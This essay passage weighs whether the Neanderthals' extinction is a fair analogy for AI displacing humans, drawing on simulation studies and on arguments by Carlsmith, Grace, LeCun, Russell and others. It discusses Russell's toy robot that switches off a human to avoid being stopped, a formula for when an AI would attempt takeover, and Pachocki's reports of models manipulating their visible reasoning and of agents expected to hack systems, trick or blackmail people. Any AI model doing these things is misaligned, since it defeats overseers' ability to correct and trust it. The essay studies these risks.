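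When the team changed only the climate, Neanderthals retreated to the west and south of the continent but seldom died out. When modern humans were present in small numbers, Neanderthals went extinct in only 2% of simulations, according to Rueda. Their chances of survival fell steeply when modern humans became numerous and spread into occupied territory. Modern humans reached population densities up to 25% higher than those of Neanderthals, especially in central and eastern Europe. Most of the simulated extinctions happened between 48,000 and 39,000 years ago, which fits the archaeological dates.

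*What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (Anthropology & Primatology, 2026) sorted its simulation runs with a classification tree, a statistical method that splits cases into branches according to their settings. One branch held 12,982 runs, and Neanderthals had died out by the end of 98.2% of them. That figure describes only runs that share certain settings, and the researchers decided how many runs to give each combination of settings, so it isn't the probability that modern humans caused the extinction. A model like this can show that a cause would have been sufficient under stated conditions, but the real extinction happened only once, and we don't know what the actual conditions were.

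The most important result for the analogy is in the abstract of the preprint *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal*, which reports that the arrival of modern humans made Neanderthal extinction more likely "without requiring a selective advantage". The preprint and news accounts of the published version agree that climate alone rarely sufficed and that the spread of modern humans mattered. So modern humans may well have been the cause, as the second premise says, without being better at anything. Another population living off the same herds would have been enough to stop the Neanderthals recovering from a bad period.

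### Group networks

Connections between groups are important in both the preprint and the published study. A band that has lost most of its young adults may die out unless neighbours are close enough to supply partners. Rueda reports that Neanderthals went extinct in 16% of simulations when their bands ranged widely, and much more often when they did not.

Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026) studied habitat in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*. They found that suitable land remained available to both species throughout, which is evidence against climate stress as the sole cause. They also compared how well each species' regions were linked. According to SciTechDaily, Neanderthal regions had weaker links in eastern Europe and stronger ones in Iberia. In the west, the arrival of modern humans may have added stress to populations already under pressure.

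This agrees with the simulations about the value of connections. But if Neanderthals in Belgium and France were well connected, as the Nature genomes suggest, and still disappeared, isolation can't be the whole explanation there. However, their connections might have broken down only in the Neanderthals' last few centuries, as modern humans settled the land between groups, and few genomes date from that time.

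### Chance or advantage?

Other models ask whether chance alone could have produced the replacement. Imagine that Europe has room for 100 bands, ten of them modern human. Whenever a band dies out, another band, picked at random, splits in two and fills the gap. Eventually the descendants of a single band will occupy the whole continent. If all bands are equal, each has the same chance of being that band, so modern humans take over with a probability of 10%. If modern human bands are 5% more likely to be the ones that split, the probability rises to about 39%, and with a 10% advantage it is about 61%. (For a relative advantage *r*, *i* incoming bands and *N* bands in all, the probability is (1 − *r*^−*i*)/(1 − *r*^−*N*).)

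On these assumptions, chance is a poor explanation because Neanderthals would usually have kept Europe. In 2017, Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman instead assumed that modern humans arrived repeatedly from outside. Modern humans then eventually replace Neanderthals even if neither group has an advantage, because new arrivals replace modern human bands that die out, but Neanderthals cannot return once their last band is gone.

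*Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* found that models based on an advantage for modern humans and models based on chance can both produce replacement, but they need different starting conditions and differ in how reliably and how fast they produce it. It concluded that the available evidence fits an advantage better than chance. Axel Timmermann's 2020 model, which compared abrupt climate change, interbreeding and competition, also supports an advantage. It reproduced the disappearance realistically only when modern humans were considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

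These results conflict with the preprint by Vidal-Cordasco and his colleagues, and resolving the conflict would take better evidence on the size of each population and the rate of migration. A model setting that makes modern humans better at getting food could also represent something other than greater intelligence. It could equally represent better hunting methods, a broader diet or a different social structure, all of which Amadei and colleagues list among the advantages researchers have proposed.

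Population size and culture also overlap as explanations. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (2026) builds on the theory that larger populations maintain and accumulate more knowledge through social learning, and that better technology then feeds larger populations. This feedback can create two stable states, a small population with simple technology and a large one with advanced technology. Two populations whose members were equally able could end up in different states, and the larger one would have an advantage when they met. This supports the restated premise about knowledge and organisation much better than it supports Tegmark's version.

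### Other hominins

If other hominins also vanished soon after modern humans reached them, coincidence would be a less plausible explanation of the Neanderthals' disappearance, but too little evidence survives to check. Denisovans left DNA in people now living in Oceania, so they also had children with modern humans, but nobody knows when or how they died out. *Homo floresiensis*, a small-bodied species on Flores, seems to have vanished roughly when modern humans were spreading through the region, but no site has shown the two together. Researchers know *Homo naledi*, a small-brained species, only from South African cave fossils roughly 300,000 years old, and it could have died out at almost any time since.

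## Evidence from argument: does the case carry over to AI?

Even if modern humans did displace the Neanderthals by being smarter, the analogy still depends on two other premises: that smarter agents generally displace or dominate less intelligent ones, and that superintelligence would relate to us as modern humans did to Neanderthals. Fossils and genomes can't settle either premise, so most of the evidence consists of arguments.

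### From one case to a general rule

One of the few direct arguments about the Neanderthal case took place in the comments under Joseph Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good. A sceptic objected to the idea that powerful agents who don't share your values will have reason to overthrow you by force. Hardly any two people fully share their values, the sceptic wrote, so by that reasoning we should have seen far more violent takeovers than we have.

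Another reader replied that the usual reasons for expecting peace had applied to the Neanderthals too. Attacking them was dangerous, and trade would have avoided that danger. Modern humans were also divided and probably often fought one another. Neanderthals went extinct anyway, and the reader thought modern humans were largely the cause. AIs might likewise compete with us for land and energy, and their numbers might grow faster than ours.

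The sceptic replied that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one, but rejected the stronger claim that this happens by default. According to that claim, the more intelligent population will seek resources and control as a means to its other goals, unless its values are aligned with those of the other side.

One case can prove that such encounters sometimes end in extinction, but showing that they do so by default takes many cases, including those where both populations survived. People cite the Neanderthals because they disappeared, and a case picked for its outcome is very weak evidence of how common that outcome is. A randomly chosen case would be stronger evidence. If we first considered every frequency of extinction from 0 to 100% equally likely, one extinction in a randomly chosen case would raise the probability that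 extinction is the usual outcome from 50% to 75%. (The probability density of the frequency *p* becomes 2*p*, and the area under it from ½ to 1 is ¾.)

I think the sceptic conceded too much. In the same comment, the sceptic said the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent is rather weak. If so, the Neanderthal case can't prove even the weaker claim, which requires a less intelligent population.

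The Neanderthal example works better against the idea that the losses an attacker would suffer will protect us. The prospect of heavy losses deters an agent that is deciding whether to attack, which is the decision Carlsmith's post analyses. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at *T*, a failed one at *F* and its best peaceful alternative at *B*. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds (*B* − *F*)/(*T* − *F*). If failure is worth 0, success 100 and the peaceful alternative 90, the chance must exceed 90%. Carlsmith objects that the classic arguments for AI risk assume takeover would be very easy, which makes this trade-off disappear.

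Modern humans may never have decided to wage war on the Neanderthals. The Neanderthals could have disappeared simply because each band of modern humans hunted where game was plentiful, and in that case deterrence would not have helped them.

Trade offers some protection against gradual displacement, but it doesn't guarantee people a living. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs with different values from ours to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade with us, because both sides gain from specialisation. These gains exist even when one side is better at everything. But if an AI can do someone's job for a dollar a day, few employers will pay a person much more, while AI's demand for land and energy may raise the cost of living. This is Moravec's mechanism again, and people who own property could withstand it for longer than people who live on wages.

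Other animals might supply the many cases that the stronger claim needs, but some of them don't support it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to mice. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), says the same of elephants and gnats. A defender can fairly reply that these animals hardly compete, whereas Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same herds. But this changes the premise to say that the better competitor displaces its rivals, and intelligence is only one of the things that can make a species a better competitor.

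*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* challenges the rule by looking at much longer periods. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. Larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. General intelligence may be the only survival strategy that has led a species to endanger itself, for example with nuclear weapons. The paper concludes that the survival value of general intelligence is unproven, and that even a well-aligned AI would inherit the danger.

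The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets one species against a whole group of related species. How long a lineage lasts is also a different question from what happens when two populations meet. Humans could be a short-lived species and still wipe out the rhinos first. Similarly, an AI that eventually destroyed itself could still displace us first.

### Culture and numbers

Human power may come less from individual intelligence than from accumulated knowledge and cooperation. Carlsmith points out that a lone, uneducated human would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. She also notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though they included John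 von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than any one person to match what a whole society can do.

This fits the prehistoric evidence well, since the gap in ability predicted from skulls is small (0.14 SD at most). But it is less reassuring about AI than it first appears, because AIs could have culture and numbers too. Copying an AI is much easier than raising and educating a child, and AIs can pass information to one another more easily than humans can. Carlsmith notes that they could form groups and develop their own technology. Grace guesses that AIs will be better than humans at absorbing what humanity already knows and at coordinating, so comparing individual minds may understate the strength of their position.

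Her remaining doubt is that humans may not grant AIs the jobs, pay, property and legal rights that determine how much a person can do in a modern society. If an AI's earnings go to its owners, it doesn't build up power by working. Neanderthals had no comparable protection, since modern humans didn't need their permission to hunt.

### If arrival and numbers were enough

In some of the simulations of ice-age Europe, the spread of modern humans made Neanderthal extinction more likely even though modern humans had no selective advantage. If the real replacement happened that way, it supports worrying about any competitor that multiplies quickly and uses the things we need, regardless of its intelligence, but it doesn't support the rule that smarter agents win.

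AI could multiply far faster than any human population. Suppose two populations share a continent that is always full, and one of them grows 1% faster per generation. Its share of the total will rise from 10% to 90% in about 440 generations, or 11,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Now suppose the number of running AI copies doubles every year while the human population stays the same. AIs would go from 10% to 90% of the combined total in a little over six years. (In both cases the ratio between the two populations has to change 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1.)

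However, AIs could be copied in large numbers without displacing people. AIs run on chips and electricity that people produce and can withhold, whereas modern humans found their own food. The needs of AIs and people also overlap only partly, on energy, land and, for people who depend on wages, paid work. The population models are therefore most relevant to a future in which AIs can secure their own supplies, or in which the people who run them have strong reasons to keep expanding.

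Scale matters in the models too, where Neanderthals seldom went extinct when there were few modern humans. If anything carries over to AI, it is that the number of systems and how fast they spread matter separately from how intelligent each one is.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and AI has not been through natural selection. Even among animals, intelligence doesn't always come with a drive to dominate. Orangutans are intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance.

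In an exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell replied with a toy model. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a small probability ε that a human will switch the robot off first, but the robot can press a button that switches off the human. Pressing it raises the chance of delivering the coffee from 1 − ε to 1, so the robot's best strategy is to press it, however small ε is, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct.

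LeCun answered that only very foolish engineers would build such a robot without safeguards, and Zador answered that attacking humans would invite retaliation. Both replies in effect add a penalty for pressing the button. If the coffee is worth 1 and the penalty is *c*, the robot presses the button only when ε is greater than *c*, so even a modest penalty can change what it does. But someone has to think of that penalty, and of one for every other harmful shortcut. As an example of how people correct objectives, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell took the same example as proof that people do give powerful systems the wrong objective.

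The Neanderthal case suggests a simpler reply, which doesn't depend on off switches. Groups can compete for resources without wanting to dominate anyone. Modern humans could have deprived Neanderthals of game just by hunting for food.

Modern humans did want food and children, though. LeCun and Zador are right that an AI doesn't automatically have these desires. Its demand for resources would have to come from the goals it acquires in training or from the people and companies that use it. Competition between companies could create a lot of demand, even if no AI wanted anything for itself.

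### We build AI, but nobody built modern humans

Carlsmith thinks a more important weakness of the species comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas we will control much of the process that produces AI. Neanderthals had no control over what modern humans were like either. In the 2019 debate, LeCun went further and predicted that AI would be much easier to control than people, because engineers can change its objectives directly.

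Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a less controllable process in *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step a vast number of times, which produces a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully explain. They can reward it for following written principles, but it may fail to apply them in situations unlike its training. They can also train it on examples of good conduct, but later training on very hard tasks may teach it to bend its reasoning to reach the goal. In one incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training.

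OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. I think this testimony deserves considerable weight, because an AI company gains much less from admitting that it can't fully control its products than it may gain from making them sound powerful.

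It weakens Carlsmith's objection but doesn't remove it. Dog breeders shaped dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. AI developers can test a system, retrain it, limit how many copies run or decide not to release it, and Neanderthals could do none of this to modern humans. But many developers are making these choices at once, and a lab that stops doesn't stop the others, much as no single Neanderthal band could have kept modern humans out of Europe. Unlike the bands, labs and governments can negotiate, and Pachocki wants international coordination on AI development to become a top priority.

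### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject the fourth premise. They criticise both utopian and dystopian forecasts for treating AI as something like "a separate species". They compare it instead to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human direction. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into capability and power. A system can be very good at tasks and still have little control over events, and they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations.

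They base their view of the pace on the steps between an invention and its effects. Companies have to turn a model into products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to adapt. In *AI Normal Technology*, a set of slides, Narayanan gives the example of AI passing the bar exam, which is little evidence of its usefulness to lawyers because they don't spend their days answering exam questions. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Kapoor also argues that even capable systems gain power in the real world only through the choices of people and institutions.

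The prehistoric evidence supports their distinction between power and capability. Modern humans may have ended up with all of Europe without being more capable than Neanderthals as individuals.

Critics mostly accept that adoption takes time. *AI is not normal technology* agrees that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines did that work too. Institutions might also hand over power themselves, one sensible decision at a time, as in Aguirre's scenario. Pachocki expects some agents to pursue their own objectives by breaking into computer systems and by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people, so these agents might not wait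 for an institution's approval.

A slow pace also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Neanderthals shared Europe with modern humans for thousands of years and still disappeared. A slow pace does give us time to notice and respond. A Neanderthal could hardly have known that the whole population was shrinking, whereas we can measure what AI is doing and pass laws about it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is reassuring only if we use that time.

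### Is there a counterpart to interbreeding?

Neanderthals disappeared partly because they had children with modern humans and merged into their population. People and AIs can't have children together, so any merger between them could only loosely resemble that one.

One candidate is culture, because language models learn from human writing, so a future run by AIs would inherit something from us. Another is a physical merger between people and machines, which the sceptic on the forum thought might be our best hope of surviving in the very long run, "perhaps like the Neanderthals". A third is delegation, which would follow the same arithmetic as genetic dilution. If people hand over 5% of their remaining decisions to AI each year, they keep only about a tenth after 45 years, although no single year looks like a takeover.

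None of these closely resembles what happened in Europe. A child with one Neanderthal parent was a person with a life of their own, and some of those children have descendants today. A model trained on our books carries on part of our culture, but it isn't anyone's child, and we don't know whether it has experiences at all. If AI displaced us, our loss could therefore be more complete than the Neanderthals'.

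### A mirror for modern fears

Peter Sahlins, an emeritus professor of history at Berkeley, thinks explanations of why the Neanderthals disappeared often reveal more about the people who propose them than about the Neanderthals. Sahlins (2026), in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'*, presents extinction theories as projections of modern fears. In Popular Archaeology's *Ancient DNA in the Neanderthal Mirror*, he calls the traditional story, in which smarter newcomers conquer and replace primitive natives, a "colonial fable" that has survived despite the genetic evidence.

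The Neanderthal analogy relies on the same story that Europeans told in the nineteenth century, that modern humans won by being smarter. People who worry about AI now tell it with us in the Neanderthals' position. Fear of AI can't have created this belief, which is much older, but it may explain why the story still appeals to people now that the evidence for it has weakened.

Sahlins's point applies to the alternative theories as well. A society worried about climate change may be too ready to blame the climate for the Neanderthals' disappearance, and one that values diversity may be too ready to explain it by interbreeding. His argument is a good reason to check the prehistory before drawing lessons from it, but where a theory comes from doesn't settle whether it is true.
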